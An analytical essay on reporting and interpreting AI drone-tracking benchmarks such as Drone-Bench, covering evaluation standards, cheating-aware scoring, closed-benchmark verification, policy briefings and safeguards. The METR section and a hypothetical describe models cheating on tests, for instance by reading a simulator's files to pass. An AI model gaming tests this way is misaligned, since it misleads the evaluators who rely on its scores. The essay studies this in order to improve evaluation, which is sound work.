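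The number of attempts is also hard to interpret without knowing what feedback the model received. After each of the twelve launches in Anthropic's simulated strike test, the model received the outcome, the closest distance to the target, camera footage, sensor logs and the flight path. It would have had much less to work with if it had learned only whether each launch hit or missed. In the humanoid robot benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced scenes with different layouts and lighting. The same model would probably score lower without practice.

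Testers also have to explain how they score incomplete runs. In Anthropic's payload test, the simulated drone carried three payloads, and the score depended on the median miss distance of those it released. A program that released only one would get its score from that one. To know how often the software does the whole job, readers need the number of releases as well as the miss distances.

Cost belongs in the report because it affects who could repeat the result. AI processing for Robocurve's robot arms cost an average of $164.34 per attempt with the original controls and $12.72 with the new ones. Only half of the attempts with the original controls succeeded, so each success cost about $329, or 26 times as much as with the new controls.

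All this need not take much space. Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, which tests models on 30 long programming tasks, fits most of the important figures into one row per model. Claude Opus 5.5, using the Claude Code agent, completed 32.7% of the tasks on average (confidence interval 18.7% to 47.3%). GPT-6 Astra, using Codex, completed 28.0% (13.3% to 42.0%). The intervals overlap so much that the scores give little reason to prefer either model. The table also includes partial completion, time and cost. Opus 5.5 got 84.7% of the way to a solution on average, so a reader who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate how often it completed a task.

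*Fly-by-Code* (2026), a paper on AI agents that control drones by writing programs, has separate appendix sections on information access, completion judgments and resource use, among others. A report on a ten-flight pilot could use the same headings, with a paragraph under each, for details that don't fit in a table.

### What existing standards ask for

Much of this checklist overlaps with existing guidance. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that developers publish about their models. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but most of it applies equally well to drones. It covers how the test is relevant to a threat, how it was built and scored, how testers tried to get the model's best performance, and the results, baseline and interpretation.

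STREAM's guidance on interpretation is particularly useful because it asks developers to explain which results would have changed their conclusion. For example, a rescue service might write before its first flight that it will not call the software ready if the drone follows the wrong person even once. Without such a statement, testers can easily decide afterwards that a bad flight was unimportant.

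The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight because developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, so a rescue service or a small testing company doesn't have to follow it. The chapter specifies four risks for all such models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tracking people with drones isn't one of them, so a developer would have to evaluate it under the code only if the developer identified it as a further systemic risk.

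The code's requirements are still a good standard for a pilot that a developer might rely on. Evaluations need *internal validity*, which means that the result is accurate within the test and does not come from a flaw in the method. A test has poor internal validity if, for example, the simulator accidentally gives the program the worker's position, because the program can then follow her perfectly without using the camera. Evaluations also need external validity, and they need *reproducibility*, which means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

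The code also covers *elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best performance. Testers have to match what people who might misuse the model could realistically do, which can conflict with other duties. Anthropic restricted its models' searches in the test of locating people from their posts, partly to protect the users' privacy, and tells readers that this may have lowered the scores. It expects that unrestricted searching and several rounds of investigation would locate people more accurately, but wants to be cautious about whether and how to test this. That seems reasonable, since the test uses real people's posts.

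The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, including their statistical uncertainty. It suits the software versions of Drone-Bench's sub-tasks better than flights in a real office, where a gust from an open window can affect the result. A report that claims to follow NIST AI 800-2 should state which version of the guidance it used, because later versions may differ.

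A small pilot study with real flights could have someone outside the development team keep the score and film every flight. This follows the practice in NIST's score sheets for drone pilots, where each station typically has a pilot, a proctor and a videographer. The proctor checks the score, so pilots do not mark their own flights. NIST also designs the courses so that all pilots perform the tasks in a similar way, which makes results comparable within the same layout.

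### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported an awkward result well. It was estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those runs. METR reported three estimates (11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours) and did not consider any of them robust.

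The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest. If METR had published only one, readers would have seen a precise-looking number without knowing that it depended mostly on a scoring decision.

The same problem could arise in a test of drone software. Suppose a model tries to work out the drone's position in ten runs. It passes four honestly, fails two, and in the other four finds the correct position in one of the simulator's files. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count the cheating runs as failures, 67% if they leave them out, and 80% if they count them as successes.

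The 40% is the relevant figure for a user who needs working software, because a program that reads the simulator's files would be useless in a real building. The 67% probably overstates how well the model does without cheating if it cheats mainly on runs it would otherwise have failed. The 80% measures only how often the scoring program accepted the result. A report that gives all three figures and describes the cheating lets readers choose the figure that fits their question.

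GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the 15 models in Drone-Bench's July results. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention whether Andon Labs checked for cheating. A developer who wanted to rely on the scores would have reason to ask, though the omission isn't evidence that any model cheated.

### How much is public about Drone-Bench

The table applies the checklist to Anthropic's account of Drone-Bench. Anthropic refers readers to Andon Labs' post for more details, so information missing from Anthropic's account may be public elsewhere.

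| Item | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Stated in part | Names all 15 models, but gives no run dates or reasoning settings |
| Tools and information | Stated in part | Describes the inputs to each sub-task, but not the agent software or any internet access |
| Attempts and feedback | Stated in part | Mentions ten simulations, but not the limit on submissions or the feedback after each |
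| Scoring rule | Stated in part | Explains what counts as a pass, but not how to calculate each score |
| Every run | Stated in part | Gives best and average results, but not individual runs |
| Baseline | Stated in part | Describes the team's expertise and use of coding agents, but not its hours or number of tries |
| Real flights and videos | Stated in part | Shows a success and a failure, but not the number of flights or how the testers chose the clips |
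| Safeguards | Not in Anthropic's account | Active safeguards and number of refusals |
| Elicitation effort | Not in Anthropic's account | Time spent on improving each model's performance |
| Design, running and publication | Stated | Andon Labs designed the test in consultation with Anthropic and ran it, and the two published together |
| Funding | Not in Anthropic's account | Who paid for the work |
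| Limits | Stated | Slow drones, one floor plan, few people and no outdoor crowds |

Anthropic deserves some credit for showing Fable 5 flying the drone into a wall, since the company could easily have published only the clip in which the model follows someone well. Counts of real flights would be more useful, but they are uncommon in this field. Of the earlier systems Park and colleagues reviewed, only two had quantitative results from a real drone, and neither set of results included a comparison of different models in flight.

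The missing individual results may be the easiest gap to fill. If all 15 models made ten runs on each of the five sub-tasks, there are 750 scores, which would fit in a small spreadsheet. The scores alone would not help anybody fly a drone, but readers could use them to calculate how much each model's results vary and to check the claim that average runs trail the best runs by about six months.

Other benchmarks already provide data like this. A Stanford University website has individual results for *FlySearch*, covering ten models and 1,384 test items. Readers can see whether two models failed on the same scenes, which average scores can't show. For Blueprint-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, Epoch AI's data export includes the raw scores and their standard errors. The raw scores are useful because Epoch AI's chart shows every score below the random baseline as zero, so an agent that did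 worse than chance looks the same as one that matched it.

Elicitation could affect the trend across the 15 models. If Andon Labs improved its agent software while watching the newest models, then ran the older models with the same software, that software would probably suit the newer models better and make progress look faster than it was. Safeguards could have the opposite effect. If a newer model sometimes refused to write surveillance software and got a zero for it, its average would understate its ability. Anthropic's account does not give enough information to tell whether either happened.

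### What a closed benchmark protects

A *closed benchmark* is one whose tasks are not public. Keeping Drone-Bench closed makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tasks. It also keeps the staff's baseline software private, which matters because a stalker could use it without help from an AI model.

But outsiders then have to take much of the test on trust. They can't check whether a program could pass Localize without using the camera picture, or whether a bug gives good maps low scores. They also can't tell how good the staff's mapping software was, although every Reconstruct score depends on it. Andon Labs benefits from attention to its benchmark, so an independent check would make the results more convincing, even if the company was careful.

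Most of the checklist can be shared openly, because knowing the number of runs, the staff hours or the funder doesn't help anyone follow people. The risky parts are the baseline code, complete records of the models' work, and any wording that overcame a refusal. Testers can describe their effort without revealing the method, for instance by reporting that two engineers spent a week improving the instructions.

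They can also publish statistics about the records. Anthropic reports that, between launches in the strike test, Claude Opus 5 changed about 9% of its lines of code, compared with 25% for Claude Mythos Preview. Other researchers can then consider a possible explanation for Opus 5's better results without seeing the code.

A trusted third party, such as METR or a government institute, could check the rest. For Drone-Bench, it might work like this:

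1. Before testing a model, Andon Labs publishes a *cryptographic hash* of the tasks, scoring rules and baseline. This is a short code calculated from the files, and changing even one character in the files would change it.
2. After the test, the third party receives the files under a confidentiality agreement and calculates the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the files since Andon Labs published it.
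3. The third party scores a random sample of the saved programs again and reads some of the models' records to look for cheating.
4. It publishes what it checked, what it found and what it could not check. Andon Labs can ask it to remove details that would help someone misuse the software, but not criticism.

The sample can be small. If 5% of the recorded scores were wrong, checking 50 random ones would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^50). It is better to rescore saved programs than to ask the model for new ones, because a new program could get a different score even if the original record was correct. The third party would need to use the same random conditions in the simulator for the same reason.

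This check would be weaker if Andon Labs or the model's developer chose and paid the third party, because the third party might lose future work by writing a harsh report. The check would also confirm the scores only for the one office in Drone-Bench. The third party could learn more by preparing a second office and keeping it secret from both companies.

### Whether to publish such tests at all

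Andon Labs has defended Drone-Bench in discussions with readers. It thinks it is better to know what models can do, because knowing is the first step towards any defence, though it accepts that such tests can also help people with bad intentions. Holder makes a similar argument for *DroneBench*, a separate test of drone control. He thinks the reasons for testing models' biological capabilities also apply to testing their ability to operate machines.

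The objection is that publishing a result can create competition. A company or country that learns it is behind might try to catch up on something it had ignored. Keeping the tasks secret only partly prevents this, because a developer can use the public descriptions of the five sub-tasks to create similar ones for training.

Drone-Bench seems more likely to encourage a race between AI companies than between countries. Armed forces already use self-guiding drones, so they probably didn't get the idea from the benchmark, but its results rank the companies' models by name. OpenAI's Astra passed the benchmark within about two months of the July results. This isn't good evidence of a race, because general improvement in the models would produce the same result. OpenAI could help settle the question by disclosing whether it trained Astra on drone tasks.

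A member of the Andon Labs team also argued that loss of control over AI worried them more than misuse, which makes it less important whether American or Chinese models are ahead. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because developers who are racing each other have less time to test their models, which could also increase the risk of losing control of them.

The defence also depends on somebody using the knowledge. Anthropic introduced new safeguards against weapons development after finding that people were misusing Claude for it, not in response to a benchmark. In its account of Drone-Bench, Anthropic calls for careful decisions about human oversight but doesn't name a safeguard that resulted from the test.

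Andon Labs' argument supports sharing results with people who can act on them more strongly than it supports publishing a ranking. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. Testers could similarly send the full results to developers with a fixed publication date, perhaps 60 days later. Developers would have time to add safeguards but could not keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely.

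## Reporting a pilot to policymakers

A city councillor or the head of a rescue service usually wants to know whether a pilot's result justifies a particular decision and, unlike a developer, can't rerun the test or change the model. The same result can be strong enough for one decision and far too weak for another, so a briefing should start with the decision and then explain how well the evidence supports it.

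### Which evidence supports which action

| Evidence | Action it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A video or news story with no count of attempts | Keep watching, and ask for the counts | The Andon Labs video |
| Scored runs of several models in one setting | Fund a larger test | Drone-Bench |
| Confirmed misuse, or likely misuse that is cheap to block | Add safeguards | A developer catches someone using its model to write weapons software |
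| Counted results from several places, a comparison with existing tools, and evidence about the people affected | Restrict or permit a use | Rules on when police may follow someone with a drone |
| An operational test with the buyer's own staff, in the buyer's conditions | Buy a system | A rescue service completes 29 missions in different buildings without a failure |

The evidence doesn't have to come in this order. A developer that catches a user writing weapons software has a reason to add safeguards even if nobody has run a benchmark. A council can also restrict a use for reasons unrelated to how well the technology works. For example, some residents would object more to a police drone that follows people reliably than to one that often loses them.

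San Francisco recently faced a decision of this kind. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) explains that a 2021 law requires local boards to approve police use of "military equipment", which includes drones. In October 2026, the city's police department asked its commission to allow drones for emergency responses, investigations, training and community outreach. The draft policy prohibited random general surveillance and tracking activities protected by the First Amendment. It also limited storage of public footage to 30 days, except for open investigations. A privacy advocate asked the commissioners to require a warrant, but they sent the policy on to labour negotiations without that requirement.

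The commissioners would have learned very little from Drone-Bench. Police can already buy drones that follow people, and whether officers should need a warrant is a question of law and privacy. But the benchmark is relevant to one assumption, that following people takes a lot of work. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from being located comes from the cost of analysts' labour rather than from secrecy. If each flight needs an officer's full attention, the department can follow only a few people at once, but if software does the tracking, the main limit is the number of drones. A commissioner worried about this could ask for a cap on how many people the police may track, regardless of the latest model's score.

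Many other public bodies face similar choices. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies had received the federal waivers they need to automate drone operations, according to Techdirt's *surveillance drones*. The Federal Aviation Administration had granted only 976 such waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it sped up the process. A waiver only permits these operations, so not all of these agencies will be flying. Agencies that plan to buy a drone need operational tests of the products on offer, because a benchmark of AI models writing code for a different drone can't show whether those products work.

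### False alarms and late warnings

In 2023, remarks by a colonel named Hamilton gave rise to a story that an AI-controlled drone had killed its own operator in a US Air Force simulation. The Air Force then stated that it had "not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that the remarks appeared to be anecdotal and out of context (DroneDJ, 2023). A legislator who had drafted a rule in response would have relied on an experiment that never took place. A false alarm like this wastes work and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. The organisations that ran and published Drone-Bench are known and have released results, so it at least passes the basic check that the story failed.

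Waiting also has risks. In July, the best Drone-Bench score for mapping was less than half the baseline, and by late September a model had reportedly passed it. A government that decided in July to wait until models could make good maps would have had about two months' notice.

The 2026 international assessment of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about risks takes longer to collect. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may allow harm that earlier measures would have prevented.

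A simple model that weather forecasters use can help with the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *e* the share of that loss the action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose misuse of tracking software would cause $20 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $0.5 million and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile if the probability of misuse is above 5%. A ban on camera drones that costs $12 million and prevents 80% of the harm is worthwhile only if that probability is above 75%. At 30%, only the safeguard is worthwhile. A larger test could still change the decision about the ban, but there is no reason to delay the safeguard until then.

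These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, particularly for harms such as fear of being followed. Writing them down is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. For example, two councillors may agree on how capable the models are but disagree about how bad it is for a stranger to follow someone with a drone, a disagreement that another benchmark wouldn't resolve.

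Policymakers also need time to act. Drone-Bench roughly forecasts that models' average runs will pass all five sub-tasks by about March 2027. If a new rule takes 18 months to write and pass, a government that wanted it in force by then would have needed to start in September 2025, before Andon Labs made the benchmark public. A government could instead prepare the rule in advance and specify the result that would bring it into force.

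### Wording the uncertainty

Briefings often mix up *likelihood*, which is how probable an event is, with *confidence*, which is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, treats them separately. It assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
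| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Suppose one drone has succeeded in five of ten flights and another in 500 of 1,000. The best estimate of the chance that the next flight succeeds is about 50% for both drones, but an analyst should have much more confidence in the estimate for the second. If each drone then failed its next five flights, the first drone's success rate would fall to 33%, while the second's would still be almost 50%. By reporting low confidence, an analyst tells the reader that a little new evidence could change the estimate a lot.

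Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "We have moderate confidence that a crash is likely" could easily leave a minister unsure whether "moderate" describes the evidence or the chance of a crash. Analysts should also explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, which developments would change their judgement. A forecast about the office mission might read:

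> By the end of 2027, software written entirely by an AI model will likely (55–80%) complete the office mission in at least eight of ten counted flights. Confidence in this estimate is low because it relies mainly on simulated tasks from one office. A published series of flights with software from a current model would raise or lower the estimate.

A briefing should give the percentage range next to each probability term. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 people and the terms from Directive 203. When the range was in brackets beside the term, readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they had no guide. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note did not help much. Policymakers will therefore probably misread "likely" on page one if the briefing defines it only in an appendix.

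Officials sometimes worry that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain they were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. It is therefore better to report "ten successes in ten flights, so the true rate could be as low as 69%" than to add that "some uncertainty remains".

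Telling people that the evidence is poor can have a larger effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the risk of COVID-19. People who were told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective. Those who were told nothing about its quality responded much like those who were told it was high quality.

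If this also applies to officials reading about drones, a briefing that omits the quality of the evidence will make a small pilot look like a solid result. If the briefing says the evidence is weak, some loss of trust is the correct response. However, both studies tested members of the public on other subjects, and neither measured what policymakers decide after reading a briefing.

### Drone-Bench in the news

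Policymakers often hear about a test in the news before they see a briefing. NBC News covered Drone-Bench in August 2026, and OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* reproduces the opening of the story. In it, a drone directed by programs built with widely available AI models "stalks its human target around the house", passing through doorways and around lamps.

The only software that completes the whole mission in Anthropic's account came from Andon Labs' staff and their coding agents. If NBC's drone was running that software, "built with" AI models is accurate, but a headline like "AI wrote the code" leaves out the people who worked on it. NBC may have been describing a different flight, though, because its flight took place in a house and Anthropic's account is set in an office. In that case, the scores from the office don't measure how often the drone could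 do what NBC described.

OODA Loop adds a summary saying that models "can create software" to track a person. That is true whether the software works once in ten attempts or every time, so a policymaker who reads "can" in a news story should ask how often the model succeeds.

Mother Jones published its story about Matt Smith, the reporter whose drone crashed, in the same month. Both stories feature a journalist, a cheap drone and AI-written code, so a person or chatbot summarising the news could easily merge them into one about an untrained reporter who built a drone that stalks people. Checking who built each drone would catch this mistake. Andon Labs built the one that follows people by face, and no reporter has described building one that does so in flight.

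SFGATE covered the Andon Labs video in September, and World Journal relayed its story in Chinese. A summary box at the end of the World Journal version repeats the article's scores of above 90% and adds that the capability is already quite mature, which nothing in the article supports. People usually call a technology mature when it works routinely for ordinary users, and Drone-Bench tested neither routine use nor ordinary users.

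According to the same article, Andon Labs wants to show what people with limited programming experience can achieve with AI models. But AI experts ran the project, and the published accounts don't mention a beginner trying the mission.

### The case for a frightening video

World Journal cites unnamed critics who doubt that Andon Labs' motives are as noble as it claims and consider its safety argument a misleading distraction. Co-founder Lukas Petersson replied that the company doesn't make autonomous drone weapons and has no contracts with the US Department of Defense. He said it tests AI in obviously harmful areas so that the public and policymakers can make informed decisions about how to use AI. The company also has a café, a radio station and a shop run by AI models, which he considers part of the same effort.

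The company's lack of a Pentagon contract is relevant to its motives, but it doesn't make the video a better or worse guide to what models can do. Whatever its motives, a company could publish all of its flights or only the best one.

Petersson has a good argument for vivid demonstrations. Few councillors would learn much from being told that a model scored 47% of the baseline on Reconstruct, but in a few seconds of video they can see what kind of ability the test measures and start to consider who might misuse it. Anthropic's clip of Fable 5 hitting a wall is equally vivid and shows the software's limits just as clearly.

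The mock munition at the end of the Andon Labs video is harder to defend. Andon Labs did not score that step, so the shot makes the drone look more dangerous without adding evidence about the models. Viewers could easily conclude that the benchmark tests AI models as weapons. The company could have avoided that impression and kept the video vivid by ending it when the drone caught up with the man. Otherwise, a caption could state that the shot was staged, who wrote the software, and how many flights the team made to get the footage.

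### Three versions of one finding

A finding can be wrong by being too cautious as well as too bold. Here is an overstatement of the Drone-Bench result:

> AI can now hunt down anyone with a $100 drone.

"Anyone" turns one office with a few people into the whole world, and "hunt down" suggests someone who is trying to escape. "Can now" gives no idea how often it works. An understatement is also easy to write:

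> The tests were mostly simulations in a single office, so they tell us nothing about real drones.

This ignores the real flight on which Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the staff's software did. It also ignores the improvement across 15 models that attempted the same tasks. The evidence supports something in between:

> In tests in one office, newer AI models were better than older ones at writing software that makes a drone find and follow a person. At least one model's software reportedly matched the testers' own on all five parts of the job, but it is unclear how often it would complete the whole job in a real building.

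A busy official may want a little more than this, including what to do about it. The following brief uses one sentence each for what the testers did, what they found, what they did not test, what it means now and what to watch:

> In 2026, the company Andon Labs tested whether AI models could write software that makes a small drone find and follow a person in an office. In July, the best model matched the company's own AI-assisted software on three of five tasks on average, and in September a newer model reportedly matched it on all five. The tests did not cover other buildings, large crowds, people trying to get away, or how much the models add to drones that already follow people. The results justify paying for a larger test and reviewing safeguards, but not buying or banning a drone. The evidence most likely to change this advice would be a full count of real flights in several buildings,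 or a confirmed case of someone using such software to follow a person.

People will quote single sentences from a brief, so each one should be accurate by itself. The sentence about the test should therefore include "in an office", and the sentence about the newer model should include "reportedly", because the claim that it passed comes from a press report. If the official is making a longer-term decision, such as whether to sign a five-year contract, the brief should also include a forecast with a percentage.

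### Does passing the baseline weaken human oversight?

Pilot studies often come with policy arguments that need their own evidence. For example, Anthropic predicts that pressure to drop human oversight will grow once models reliably match the Drone-Bench baseline, because human overseers will prevent fewer expensive mistakes and start to be seen as an expense. It bases this prediction on an analogy with coding agents and presents no data on how people supervise drones.

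For example, suppose it costs $20 to have someone watch a flight, a crash costs the operator $1,000, and the watcher prevents 80% of crashes. If 10% of unwatched flights would crash, the watcher prevents an average of $80 in crash losses per flight. If only 2% would crash, that falls to $16, so an operator who considers only money will stop paying for the watcher.

In this example, the pressure to stop watching starts when the crash rate falls below 2.5%. That threshold has no direct connection to the Drone-Bench baseline. A model could match the staff's software and still crash on 10% of flights, so watching would still be well worth paying for. An operator with a very cheap drone in an empty warehouse might stop watching long before the software was as good as the staff's. Better software probably does make oversight look more expensive, as the argument claims, but the baseline is a poor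 guide to when this will happen.

The example also supports Anthropic's view that efficiency alone shouldn't decide the matter. Suppose a crash does a further $9,000 of harm to people in the building, and the operator doesn't have to pay for it. When everyone's costs are counted, the watcher is worthwhile as long as the crash rate is above 0.25%. Between 0.25% and 2.5%, the operator saves money by removing the watcher, but the added cost to other people is greater than that saving. A rule that required a watcher, or made the operator pay for all the harm, would close this gap.

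The analogy with coding is weaker in some respects. A drone's collision with a person can't be undone, unlike most bad changes to a file. Drone operators also need official permission for many kinds of flight, while a programmer can let an agent act without approval at any time. But the need for permission may not limit automation much if regulators are under the same pressure. Waivers for automated police drones have increased rapidly, which shows that demand for automation already exists, and Techdirt's account gives no indication that AI benchmarks caused it.

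Researchers could test the argument by recording how many drones each person supervises, and how often supervisors intervene, before and after a software upgrade. Its practical conclusion, that agencies should decide now which flights require a human watcher, doesn't need much evidence because an agency can set such a rule with little effort and change it later. A permanent ban on automated flight would need much more support than an analogy.

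### What Anthropic's new safeguards rest on

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found people misusing Claude for weapons development. In response, it had introduced new *classifiers*, automated filters that detect and block related requests. Such cases are the right kind of evidence for this decision because a developer needs to know that misuse happens and could do serious harm. A few confirmed cases can show both, even if nobody knows how much Claude helped.

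The cases don't show how well the classifiers work. Anthropic expects them to make mistakes because much of the engineering has both civilian and military uses. An attacker or a film crew, for example, might use software that steers a drone towards a moving vehicle. Evaluating the classifiers would require knowing what share of weapons requests they block and what share of legitimate requests they block by mistake. A classifier that blocked every request about drones would stop all the drone weapons requests, but it would also block legitimate requests from rescue teams.

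In the Vals AI study of models' willingness to mark targets, the researchers never encountered a classifier that blocked a response, NDTV reports. They asked models to draw boxes on pictures, while Anthropic describes classifiers for weapons development. The classifiers could therefore be good at catching requests for weapons software and still miss this use. The study does show a gap in protection, whatever the classifiers were meant to cover. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and promised wider testing and stronger enforcement, a response that evidence of willingness is well suited to support.

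Anthropic also announced usage rules on 8 October. They prohibit using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement, or to turn drones and other autonomous vehicles into weapons, according to NDTV. The announcement came soon after the misuse report and the SFGATE story, but the timing alone doesn't show that either led to the rules. A company can forbid a use without a benchmark, but any claim that the rules changed behaviour needs evidence. Repeating the same requests before and after a change in enforcement, and counting how many the model accepts, would be a useful check.

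These particular rules may not cover the office mission, which involves no weapon. They list "targeting" alongside fire control and engagement, so the word probably refers to weapons, and a stalker who wants a drone to follow someone might fall outside the rules. A policymaker concerned about stalking should therefore ask Anthropic how its rules and filters handle unarmed surveillance.

Anthropic also makes recommendations to governments, some of which go beyond what it tested. It wants democracies to protect their advantage in computer chips so that authoritarian governments can't develop dangerous AI as quickly. Its drone tests support part of this reasoning, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 usually did worse than Anthropic's strongest models. But they don't measure how much chip controls slow down Chinese developers, or how a delay would affect an army that already has self-guiding drones.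 Anthropic also competes with those developers, so governments should get evidence on the effects of chip controls from someone else.
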